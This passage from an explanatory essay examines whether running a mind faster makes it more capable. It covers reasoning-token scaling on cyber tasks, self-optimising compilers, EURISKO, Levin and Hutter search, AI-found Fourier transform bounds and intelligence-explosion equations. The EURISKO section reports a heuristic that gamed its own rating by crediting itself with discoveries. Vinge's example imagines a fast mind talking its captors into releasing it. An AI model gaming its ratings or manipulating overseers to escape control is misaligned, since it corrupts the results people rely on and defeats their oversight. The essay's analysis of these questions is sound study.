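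Percentages are especially misleading near 100 percent. Ord compares the share of tasks a system gets right with the average time before it makes a mistake. A system that improves from 99 to 99.9 percent gains less than one percentage point, but it makes one mistake in a thousand tasks instead of ten. Percentages also cannot exceed 100. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power at the oil company BP was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in successful drilling, after adjusting for the growing scarcity of good sites. Three such increases would add 129 points, so the relationship has to flatten.

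We can compare two systems by asking how many times faster the weaker one would have to run to match the stronger one. The answer is the same on any scale that ranks the results in the same order. If no speed-up would be enough, a difference in speed can't explain the gap between them.

### Language models that reason for longer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer, sometimes at great length. A limit on tokens therefore acts as a deadline, and raising it shows what the same model could do in the same time on faster hardware.

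*More compute, more capability* (AISI, 2026) reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved scores on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent. In a set of cybersecurity exercises, the models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

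The gains follow the pattern from chess. In March 2026, AISI found that each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate in its cyber tests. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar relationship in seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with no levelling off in the range it covered. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it would add roughly ten times as much as one doubling, as long as the success rate stays well below 100 percent.

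On other tasks, the models level off early. Every model AISI tried on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, stopped improving within the usual token limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running its code, and help little when feedback is missing or unreliable. This fits Ord's doubt about tasks with no clear way to grade an answer.

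Some models stop gaining accuracy long before they stop writing. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested models on school word problems and on MATH-500, which includes harder competition problems. Accuracy on both sets barely changed beyond 256 tokens of reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) sorted the MATH-500 problems by difficulty and found that the best limit was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and 7,500 for the hardest. These results differ, perhaps because an average over all the problems hides a gain on the hardest ones, or because models differ in how soon they settle on an answer. In *LEAPS* (2026), which tests whether models can find patterns and keep track of changes in very long texts, performance sometimes rose between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning and then levelled off.

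Longer reasoning might make answers worse. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, one model got 54 percent of problems right when it reasoned for 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, and 47 percent when it reasoned for 12,000 to 16,000. But *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) attributes falls of this kind to selection. Models finish easy problems sooner, so the problems they are still working on are more often hard ones, and accuracy on those is lower even if the extra reasoning helps. When the paper followed only the attempts that were still unfinished, accuracy rose between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens by 8.5 percentage points in a small model and 20 in a larger one. Selection may not explain everything, since *When More Thinking Hurts* found a similar fall when the researchers forced the model to keep reasoning, which should keep the easier problems in the sample.

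A model's performance can also appear to level off because of the test's design. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a flat curve may mean either that more computation doesn't help or that the test gives the model no way to use it. For instance, an agent that may submit only one answer and can't run its own code can make little use of another million tokens.

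Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models with different amounts of training on GPQA-diamond, a set of advanced science questions. To score 70 percent, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while models with the full amount needed 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although the paper's text gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. With either figure, a moderate speed-up would make up for the weaker training on this test.

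The exchange has limits. Scores levelled off in models from every period in the data, and models with more training did better at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher at every token limit, and on a test of scientific programming it gained about five times as much from each additional token. If a smaller model's score levels off below a larger one's, running it on a faster chip will not close the gap.

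### The same model on a faster chip

These measurements allow a rough estimate of what speed alone adds within a fixed time. Suppose a model gets through 100 tokens a second, so that 2.5 million tokens take about seven hours. AISI estimates that with that many tokens, the leading models it tested have an 80 percent chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same chance of completing tasks that take a person about 14 hours. A chip 20 times faster would let the unchanged model get through 50 million tokens in the same seven hours, and so complete tasks about seven times as long.

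This only works if somebody raises the token limit. If it stays at 2.5 million, the faster model does the same tasks as before and finishes in 21 minutes. The estimate also assumes the model never has to wait for anything slower than itself, such as an experiment. Bounded optimality also implies that a program tuned for the old chip may have to change to make the best use of the new one.

An owner could instead run 20 copies of the model at the original speed. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Somebody still has to recognise the successful attempt. If each attempt has no chance of success, 20 copies do no better than one. One copy running 20 times faster could make the same 20 attempts one after another in the same time. It could also make a single attempt with 20 times as many steps,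 which is more useful if each step depends on the last.

Running faster can let a system solve a new problem when its environment keeps changing while it thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tested language models on versions of the games Freeway, Snake and Overcooked that kept running while the model reasoned. It compared agents that reason briefly and react at once, agents that plan at length, and AgileThinker, a new system that does both. AgileThinker beat the other two as the games got harder and the time to respond got shorter. A faster chip would help here because the long plan would be ready before the snake hit a wall.

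### Vinge's dog and Hall's average mind

The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that speed alone could not close some gaps in intelligence. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that merely runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more. To explain the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's life would produce one human insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

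Vinge's dog example, like Walsh's dog that never learns chess, is persuasive about the limits of dogs. But Vinge's conclusion about strong superhumanity requires problems on which people would make no progress however long they had, and the example doesn't show that such problems exist. Vinge also thought that weak superhumanity would be powerful in practice. In Vinge's view, a person whose captors thought a million times more slowly would find a way to talk them into opening the door.

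Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Superintelligence 5* summarises for a reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, though it needn't be faster at the things people can do. Bostrom also described a collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds. The three would be good at different tasks at first, which Bostrom called a difference in "direct reach". But each could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" would be the same.

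Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, worked out what a human-level AI could do if it ran 1,000 times faster. It could take a college course in ten minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours, and produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall also has it reading an average book in one second, which is too generous, since a book that takes a person five hours would still take it 18 seconds. Hall found it hard not to call such a system more powerful than a human. Even so, Hall tried to distinguish its speed from the limits of what it could learn, because chimpanzees would never build even a chimp-level AI, no matter how long they worked.

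Hall asked whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 "would simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself at an accelerating rate. Hall reasoned that research scientists tend to have IQs of about 140, and that people generally think Newton and Einstein saw things ordinary people couldn't have seen in any amount of time. This is weak evidence for a threshold. An IQ score only ranks people against each other, and Hall concedes that the tests don't measure the ability to innovate. The link between IQ and science is statistical, and scientists also have training, colleagues and time that most people lack.

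Hall's more interesting worry is that a single researcher of any IQ can become set in a way of thinking and stop making progress, like the route planner that has run out of useful swaps. A scientific community keeps making progress because its members start from different assumptions and some of them turn out to be right. Running one mind a thousand times faster therefore may not match a thousand scientists. *Superintelligence 5* replies that a single fast system could try different approaches at different times. That is true if the system already tends to change its approach when it gets stuck, but a speed-up alone won't give it that tendency.

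### Could a fast dog run a better mind's program?

A more fundamental objection to the idea that some gaps are beyond speed is that a person with enough paper, time and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. If a superintelligence is a program, a person running fast enough could execute it and produce the same answers. Bostrom made this argument seventeen years before the book, in a half-serious mailing-list post called *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997). In the post, trainers teach twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights with a push of the paw, so that together they perform the basic operations of a computer. Engineers then copy the dogs' brains into a very fast machine, where the dogs follow instructions from a tape. When a bored dog makes a mistake, the majority outvotes it. If the tape holds a simulation of a genius, the dogs together produce works of genius.

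The argument is correct about what is computable, but a thousandfold speed-up is far too small to make simulating a human mind by hand practical. Hall guessed that mature, highly optimised software might match a human mind with 10 to 100 trillion operations a second. At the lower figure, a person who carries out one operation a second by hand would need about 317,000 years to simulate one second of thought. Running 1,000 times faster, the same person would need 317 years, and running a million times faster, nearly four months. The simulated mind would think as fast as an ordinary human being only if the person ran 10 trillion times faster and did nothing else.

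The larger difficulty is getting the program. Bostrom's poodles receive it on the tape, so the intelligence in their answers comes from whoever wrote the tape, and they would follow a tic-tac-toe program just as faithfully. A fast reasoner without a tape has to find the program itself. Bostrom guessed that a general recipe for intelligence might be short enough for a person to memorise, but even a short program can be hard to find, since a 1,000-bit program is one of 2^1000 candidates. As with the subsets of invoices, running 1,000 times faster lets a blind search cover programs only about ten bits longer. The reasoner would also need a way to recognise the right program when it came up.

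People don't search blindly, though. The engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, but they wrote a program that did. This is indirect reach, and it is the best reason to think that a fast human-level mind would do more than a lot of ordinary work. It would have thousands of years of its own time to design something better. A chimpanzee would not manage that even with the same amount of time. Whether an average human mind could do it, as the engineers did, is Hall's question again. There is no direct evidence, because nobody has worked on one problem for a thousand years.

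## What happens when a program speeds itself up, and where does it stop?

Programmers have long had programs that make other programs faster, and they can run one of these on itself. A compiler translates the text that programmers write into instructions that a chip can carry out. An optimising compiler also looks for instructions that do the same job in less time. If a program multiplies the same two numbers in every round of a loop, for instance, the compiler can have the chip multiply them once, before the loop starts.

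In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what happens when an optimising compiler, written in the language it translates, compiles its own source code. The result is a faster compiler. Programmers can then compile the same source code with the faster compiler, and it seems they could repeat this indefinitely.

### A compiler that compiles itself

The gains stop after one round. When the compiler compiles its own source code, it produces a version of itself that runs faster but has the same input-output behaviour, because an optimising compiler must not change what a program does. If the programmers use the faster version to compile the same source code again, the second round takes less time than the first but produces an identical copy of the faster version.

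The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, use this as a test. They have GCC compile itself several times and compare the last two versions. If the versions differ, something has gone wrong.

Yudkowsky concluded that a compiler's improvements to itself do not make it any better at improving itself. Yampolskiy describes a slightly longer process, in which an optimiser might speed itself up by 20 percent the first time and 3 percent the second, and gain nothing after a few more. The first two gains together would make it about 24 percent faster (1.20 × 1.03). These are rough figures, not measurements. A second gain is possible if the optimiser works on its own output instead of starting again from S, because one simplification can expose another.

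### When the compiler runs out of time

Yudkowsky also pointed out an exception. Suppose the compiler has too many possible optimisations to try them all, so it searches for an hour and then applies whatever it has found. This makes it an anytime algorithm. A faster copy gets further in the hour, so the second round produces a different output from the first.

Yudkowsky assumed that the first hour of searching makes the compiler 20 percent faster, and that the gain grows in proportion to the amount of searching. The new compiler gets through 1.2 times as much in an hour, so it finds a gain of 1.2 × 20 = 24 percent over the original. The next one gets through 1.24 times as much and reaches 24.8 percent. If sₙ is the speed after n rounds and the original speed is 1, then

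sₙ₊₁ = 1 + k · sₙ

where k is 0.2 in this example. Starting from s₀ = 1, this gives

sₙ = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

If k is below 1, the terms shrink and the sum approaches 1/(1 − k), which is 1.25 when k is 0.2. If k is 1, every round adds as much speed as the original compiler had. If k is above 1, each round adds more speed than the last.

| k | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Limit |
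|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.248 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | none |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | none |

The number k is how much new speed each unit of existing speed produces. Over the first three rounds, a compiler with a k of 0.9 does almost as well as one with a k of 1, but it will never run more than ten times as fast as the original. From those rounds alone, an observer would have trouble telling which compiler was going to stop getting faster.

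Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportional gains unrealistic, and it probably overstates the compiler's gains, since a search usually finds the large, easy savings first. Suppose the first hour triples the compiler's speed, as it does when k is 2, but each later doubling of the search adds only as much speed as the original compiler had. The first four rounds then give speeds of 3, 4.6, 5.2 and 5.4 times the original, and the compiler never reaches 5.5. With proportional gains, it would have reached 31 by the fourth round. Speed grows without limit only if k stays at 1 or above as the compiler improves, and a large gain in the first round is little evidence that it will.

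### Tools that help to build better tools

In the same debate, the programmer Tim Tyler objected that programs already contribute to their own development. Tyler had worked on refactoring tools, which rearrange a program's text to make it easier to read and extend without changing what the program does, for example by renaming a function everywhere it occurs. Developers of these tools also use them on the tools' own code, which helps to speed up the tools' improvement. The tools can't do this without people, but Tyler considered partial automation very significant progress. Tyler expected machines to get better at modifying code through thousands or even millions of tiny steps, without any sudden leap.

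Refactoring complicates the compiler argument because it makes the next improvement easier to write, even though it doesn't change a program's answers and often doesn't change its speed. A change can therefore help with later improvements without making the program faster or more capable.

Another participant replied that people, not machines, were writing the code for each of Tyler's tiny steps, and that the process would be different if machines could do it faster. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about the computer mouse. A mouse may make engineers a little better at designing computers, but it doesn't design the next mouse, so k stays below 1. He put the advantage of having a computer at 10 percent, which the economist Robin Hanson thought far too low. Yudkowsky answered that only the part of the gain that goes into making better tools counts.

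The human share of the work limits the speedup even if the tools are excellent. Suppose developers spend half their time rearranging code and half deciding what to build. A tool that did all the rearranging instantly would double their output, and no further improvement to the tool would help them. The reply to Tyler was fair in 2008, but it depended on how much of the work people still did. AI systems now write code that speeds up the training of other AI systems.

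### EURISKO

An optimising compiler has to preserve a program's answers, which might be why its gains run out. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, had no such restriction. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". It also had heuristics for inventing and changing heuristics, and these could apply to themselves. For example, it replaced the rule about extreme cases with one about cases close to the extremes. Lenat spent much of his effort finding a way to write the heuristics so that changing one would not usually break it.

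EURISKO worked on computer chip design and designed fleets for Traveller, a spaceship war game. Its fleet won a championship, although EURISKO had never played against a person before. But its progress gradually stopped because the changes it made to itself led to too few further useful changes, even with Lenat removing bad heuristics by hand. Lenat also reported that one new heuristic quickly received nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the system found something valuable.

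In terms of the compiler series, EURISKO's k fell below 1 even though it could change its own behaviour. Yudkowsky thought it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets a designer skip most of the bad options. It altered its heuristics either blindly or by following simple rules. Lenat thought it lacked knowledge of the everyday world, and he later spent decades on Cyc, a project to write such knowledge down. We can't tell from one program from the 1980s which of them was right. On either account, though, a faster computer would mainly have let EURISKO try more bad changes per hour.

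### How fast can a fixed function get?

Even with unlimited time, a compiler can't reduce a program below the minimum number of steps its task requires. Mathematicians know this minimum for a few tasks. For example, a program sorting a million names has to work out which of 1,000,000! possible orders it has received. Each comparison of two names has two possible results, so m comparisons can distinguish at most 2^m orders. The program therefore needs at least log₂(1,000,000!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.5 million. Good methods already need between 18.5 and 20 million, so a self-optimising sorting program would soon have almost nothing left to gain.

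This bound covers only programs that compare names with each other. A program can instead deal the names into piles by their last letter, gather the piles in order, deal them out again by the second-to-last letter, and so on back to the first. This sorts the names without ever comparing two of them. Any proof that a program can't get faster assumes a list of permitted operations, and a program that uses an operation outside that list may run faster than the proven limit.

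For most tasks, nobody knows the minimum. The mathematician Leonid Levin nevertheless showed in 1973 how to solve many problems about as fast as the best program for them, without knowing what that program is. Levin search works whenever a computer can check a proposed answer, as with the invoices that have to add up to a payment. It runs every possible program side by side, and halves a program's share of the time for each additional bit of its length. It stops as soon as one of them produces an answer that passes the check. If some program of l bits would solve the problem in t steps, including the check, Levin search needs at most about

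2^l · t steps.

The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the number of invoices, so Levin search is as fast as the best program in the usual mathematical sense, which ignores constant factors. But for a program of 1,000 bits, the factor is about 10^301. Yampolskiy describes a brute-force approach to recursive self-improvement based on Levin search. He notes that it is guaranteed to find a better program if one exists, but is not feasible in practice.

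In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), Hutter extended the idea to problems whose answers are hard to check. His algorithm starts with a correct but possibly very slow program. It searches all possible proofs for ones showing that some other program always gives the same answers and finishes within a stated time. Meanwhile, it runs the fastest program it has found so far. For large enough inputs, it takes about five times as long as the fastest program that has such a proof and a time limit that is quick to compute. Finding the proof adds a delay that doesn't depend on the size of the input but grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 typed characters, could take more than 10^300 steps to find.

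Some functions have no fastest program. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that for certain functions, every program has an equivalent that is exponentially faster on all but a finite number of inputs. If a program takes 2^1000 steps on a large enough input, the faster one takes at most 1,000, and a third program is exponentially faster than the second on still larger inputs. An endless series of speed-ups is therefore mathematically possible, but every program in the series gives the same answers.

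However, a self-improving program could not follow that series. Blum constructed the functions for the proof, and they do nothing useful. Blum also proved in 1971 that no general procedure can turn a program into a significantly faster equivalent of this kind. Hutter's algorithm does not contradict Blum's theorem, because the algorithm considers only speed-ups that it can prove.

Hutter's algorithm also never improves its own way of searching for proofs. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, could rewrite its proof search too. It contains a complete description of its own code and hardware, its goal, and some assumptions about its environment. One part of the program works on the task while another looks for a proof that a particular rewrite is worth making. The machine changes its code only after proving that rewriting now has a higher expected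 value than keeping the current code and continuing to search, since it might find a better rewrite later.

The goal can be anything the designer can write down precisely, so a Gödel machine could change its behaviour as well as its speed. If its assumptions are true, it will never make a rewrite that lowers its expected success at that goal. But the theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel that gave the machine its name implies that some useful rewrites can't be proved useful. Finding the first proof may also take as long as Hutter's search. Yudkowsky accepted that the design was truly recursive, but thought the problem was harder than Schmidhuber seemed to believe.

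Yampolskiy contrasts these brute-force searches with a system that has some scientific competence and uses it to design and test its own replacement. Such a system lacks the guarantee of brute-force search, but its search might finish.

### The Fourier transform in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, an AI system found faster methods for computing the discrete Fourier transform, one of the most widely used functions in computing. The transform takes n measurements of a signal, such as a sound recording, and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present. Each result depends on all n measurements, so the direct method takes about n² steps.

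The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, needs only about n log n steps for n measurements. It splits the measurements into two halves, transforms each half in the same way and combines the results. For n = 2^30, or about a billion measurements, log n is 30 (in base 2). The FFT then takes about 32 billion steps, while the direct method takes more than 10^18, about 36 million times as many.

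*Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) notes that n log n steps had seemed to be the minimum for a Fourier transform, as they provably are for sorting. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by an unreleased internal model (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026), including a Fourier transform that takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps. Cook gives ε as 10^−13. At n = 2^30, where the FFT takes about 32 billion steps, this formula removes about one step in three trillion, which is about a hundredth of one step in total.

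Other people soon made ε much larger. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, cite conditional results on the related problem of multiplying whole numbers, in which the saving in the exponent rose from 0.00268647 to 0.00296, then to 0.00302015 and 0.00302016597. For the Fourier transform itself, they proved a saving of 0.0030201659, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex assisting throughout. They kept the existing construction, tightened its numerical estimates and enlarged one parameter, which gained 5.9 × 10^−9 over the previous value. The construction can't raise the saving above about 0.003020165977, because an inequality it needs then fails. At n = 2^30, this work had brought the saving to about 1 percent.

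This looks like the compiler series with a small k, in which each refinement of the same design brings a smaller gain than the last. Then a new design replaced the old one. On 24 November OpenAI proved that n(log n)^(1/2+ε) steps are enough, for any ε above zero, and that at least a constant times n√(log n) steps are necessary. The saving in the exponent, which had stalled at 0.003, rose to almost 0.5, and the lower bound shows that it cannot exceed 0.5.

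Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that both bounds apply to linear circuits. Each step in such a circuit takes two values already available, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. For two measurements a and b, the Fourier transform consists of a + b and a − b, which take two steps to compute. The count leaves out moving data and preparing the constants. Lean, a program that checks every line of a mathematical proof, confirmed both bounds. A blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt the proof and reran the check within a day.

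The faster method starts with the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, and breaks it into many simple operations that each multiply by 1 or −1. When the method processes many inputs together, a polynomial gives almost all of the results exactly, and the polynomial's degree grows only with the square root of the number of operations. The few errors always occur in the same places, and a separate calculation supplies the right values there. OpenAI's model proved the lower bound by showing that any circuit with too few steps would split the Fourier transform into two tables of numbers, one whose rows are all combinations of a few basic rows and one that consists almost entirely of zeros. The Fourier transform cannot be split this way.

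### What the new method saves

At n = 2^30, the square root of log n is about 5.5, so the FFT's 32 billion steps would fall to about 5.9 billion if the two formulas had the same constant factors. For a million measurements, Maier puts the largest possible reduction at a factor of four to five.

The constants almost certainly differ. OpenAI gave none for the new method, but those of the earlier one show how large they can be. The basic building block in Yao and Liu's version transforms data along at least 21^11,640 axes, a number with more than 15,000 digits, and the amount of data doubles with every axis. No input will ever be large enough to use it. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) applies the computer science term for such algorithms, "galactic", to most of the recent AI discoveries.

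An older theorem also limits the new method in practice. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that a circuit whose constants are no larger than 1 needs at least half of n log n steps to compute the Fourier transform. No method can therefore reduce the FFT's count by more than half on such circuits. A 5.5-fold saving would need larger constants, which tend to magnify rounding errors.

The lower bound applies only to a program that must compute every frequency exactly, so it doesn't limit an engineer who can accept a different function. Many real signals contain just a few strong frequencies. In 2012 researchers at MIT published methods that find these from a small part of the measurements, in far less time than the FFT needs. On a signal with many strong frequencies, a program that uses these methods gives different answers from the exact transform, so switching to them changes the program's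 behaviour.

### The finder and the faster program

A medical scanner with a faster Fourier transform would produce the same images sooner, but finding the faster method was extremely difficult. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, discusses a similar result from OpenAI's October release, which improved on a record for multiplying whole numbers that Harvey had helped to set. In the first version, the saving in the exponent was 2^−182, too small to matter on any computer. Harvey still considered the improvement enormous, because previous records, going back to 1971, had improved on one another by factors smaller than log log n, which grows more slowly than any power of log n, however small. After two weeks of hard work on the paper proposing the algorithm, Harvey understood only a small fraction of it.

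A speed-up that takes great intelligence to find can therefore add almost no speed. Speed-ups can also be found without intelligence. Hutter's algorithm has no knowledge of Fourier transforms, but given enough time it would go through the proofs in order and find every speed-up that has a proof. A better measure of a finder's intelligence is how much of this search it avoids.

By that measure, OpenAI's model did very well. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that each result in the October release took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. The model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per solution was about $1,000 to $11,000.

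For this to count as recursive self-improvement, the speed-up would have to help OpenAI's model or its successor. But neither can use a galactic algorithm, just as a scanner can't. Moreover, a neural network spends most of its computation multiplying matrices, not computing Fourier transforms. The November release also proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^(9/4) steps and that no method can lower that exponent.

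The ideas behind a speed-up may help the finder more than the speed-up itself. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do new things with them, some practical. Such knowledge is close to what Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked. It could raise k even when the speed-up adds nothing, because it shortens the next search.

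Even a practical speed-up of one function helps a program only in proportion to the time the program spends on that function. If a program spends a tenth of its time on Fourier transforms, making them 5.5 times faster makes the whole program about 9 percent faster. This would lead to further gains only if the program used the saved time to look for more speed-ups, as the compiler with a deadline does, and as human researchers would if their minds ran on the chips they were designing.

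## Could speed alone produce an explosion?

In the simplest case of a speed explosion, human researchers would run as software on the chips they were designing, and each doubling of computer speed would take them two years of work. After the first doubling, they would move to the new chips and think twice as fast, so the next two years of work would take them one year. The doubling after that would take six months, the next would take three months, and so on.

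### Every doubling within four years

The times add up to a finite total:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

After each doubling, the time left before the four-year mark equals the time that doubling took. Ten doublings make the computers 1,024 times faster and leave about a day and a half. Twenty make them a million times faster and leave two minutes. The researchers pass every finite speed before the four years are over. Mathematicians call this a singularity, a point where a quantity reaches infinity in a finite time.

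Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but the series of shrinking doubling times that Chalmers and Hutter both quote comes from an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let the number of researchers grow instead of their speed. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, then

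dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

The first equation says that money adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper. The second says that computing gets cheaper faster as researchers are added. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubles the power per dollar every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would do it in two years. Together the equations give

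dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes c reach infinity in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.62 years if a year's spending at the starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1). With a tenth of the money it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because prices fall in the meantime.

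Solomonoff predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over 11 years, rather than an infinite number of researchers. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the weakest assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially, since past declines had depended on radically new technologies, such as the transistors that replaced vacuum tubes.

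### An economy running on its own chips

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, returned to the version in which the researchers speed up. Tyler had objected that chip engineers already use computers, so the feedback loop already exists. Yudkowsky proposed testing how much faster the engineers would work if given sealed computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that the next doubling would take 17 months instead of 18. A commenter replied that engineers couldn't simulate a modern chip on computers from ten years earlier, and Yudkowsky answered that they could connect many old computers. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would make all their work 64 times faster.

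To describe this case, Yudkowsky started from the usual exponential growth in chip speed, s = e^t, with units chosen so that the constants disappear. Here t is time by an ordinary calendar. He then supposed that speed really depends on how much time the researchers have spent working, which we can call y. For researchers with biological brains, y and t are the same, so past progress fits both assumptions equally well. For researchers who run on the chips, s = e^y, and their own time passes s times as fast as calendar time:

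dy/dt = s = e^y

Rearranging gives e^(−y) dy = dt. If y = 0 when t = 0, integrating both sides gives 1 − e^(−y) = t, and so

y = −ln(1 − t) and s = 1/(1 − t)

Both reach infinity at t = 1. One unit of time is how long chips originally took to become e (about 2.72) times faster, or about 2.9 years if their speed doubled every two years. The series of doublings took longer, four years, because its researchers got faster chips only after each full doubling, whereas in the equation they benefit from every tiny improvement immediately.

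Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) had already used the same equation, with "world knowledge" in place of research time. His *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) showed how little feedback such equations need to reach infinity in finite time. If x grows at the rate x^((n+1)/n), it reaches infinity at t = n. With an exponent of 2, this happens at t = 1, and with an exponent of 1.01, it still happens at t = 100. With an exponent of exactly 1, x grows exponentially and never reaches infinity.

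Yudkowsky did not think his scenario was realistic. It assumes that the factories' customers and investors also run on the chips, and that robots speed up along with the researchers. More importantly, he wrote that it "dodges the really difficult and interesting part of the problem", because it concerns faster minds rather than smarter ones. He did not think a chimpanzee could do in 100 years what a person does in 95, even though the two share about 95 percent of their genes. In the comments, Hanson objected that the model also omits things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include.

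### Shorter loops and bigger steps

An AI researcher can't run on a chip that is still being designed, and an AI system has to finish its successor before the successor can do any research. Improvement therefore comes in steps. The generation time is how long one system takes to produce a better one. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* showed that this time determines whether growth can reach infinity.

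Let Tₙ be the time that the nth loop takes, and let ΔAₙ be how much capability it adds. Capability can be measured in any way, including as speed. Ord proved that it reaches infinity in a finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the loop times have an infinite sum, only a finite number of loops can finish by any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability can never exceed its starting value plus that sum. If the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many loops finish within a finite time, and together they take capability past every level.

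| Time taken by successive loops, in years | Effect of successive loops on capability | Infinite in a finite time? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | squares it each time | no |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | adds 1 each time | yes, within 2 years |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | adds 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | yes, within 2 years |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | adds 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | no, the total gain stays below 2 |

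A growth curve gets steeper if each loop of improvement brings a larger gain or takes less time. But a finite number of loops can only produce finite growth, however large each gain is. If the loops shorten quickly enough, infinitely many can fit into a finite time, and even small, shrinking gains may then add up to unlimited growth. In the four-year series, the loops last 2, 1, 1/2, … years and each one doubles the speed, so the speed grows without limit within four years.

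However, growth without a singularity can be faster for decades than growth that leads to one, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability A by 2^A. The loop times have an infinite sum, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds 1/n, which does lead to a singularity. But the first would be more dangerous to live through. If both start at a capability of 1, the first passes 10^619 in just over two years, while the second takes about 40 years to gain 50 and reaches its singularity only after about 100.

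If no loop can take less than some minimum time, a singularity is impossible. If the minimum were a week, for example, only about 52 loops would fit into a year. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops, such as rewriting the software around a language model, take seconds, but they change only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements. Training a better model takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips may take decades, and a speed explosion in hardware depends on such slow loops.

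Growth can still be very fast after the loops stop getting shorter. If each week-long loop adds 10 percent, capability grows about 142-fold in a year. Ord expects that an explosion might begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research, accelerate while the loops get shorter, continue at a faster exponential rate, and finally level off. Ord also notes that Kurzweil, who is closely linked with the technological singularity, doubted there would be a mathematical one. Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

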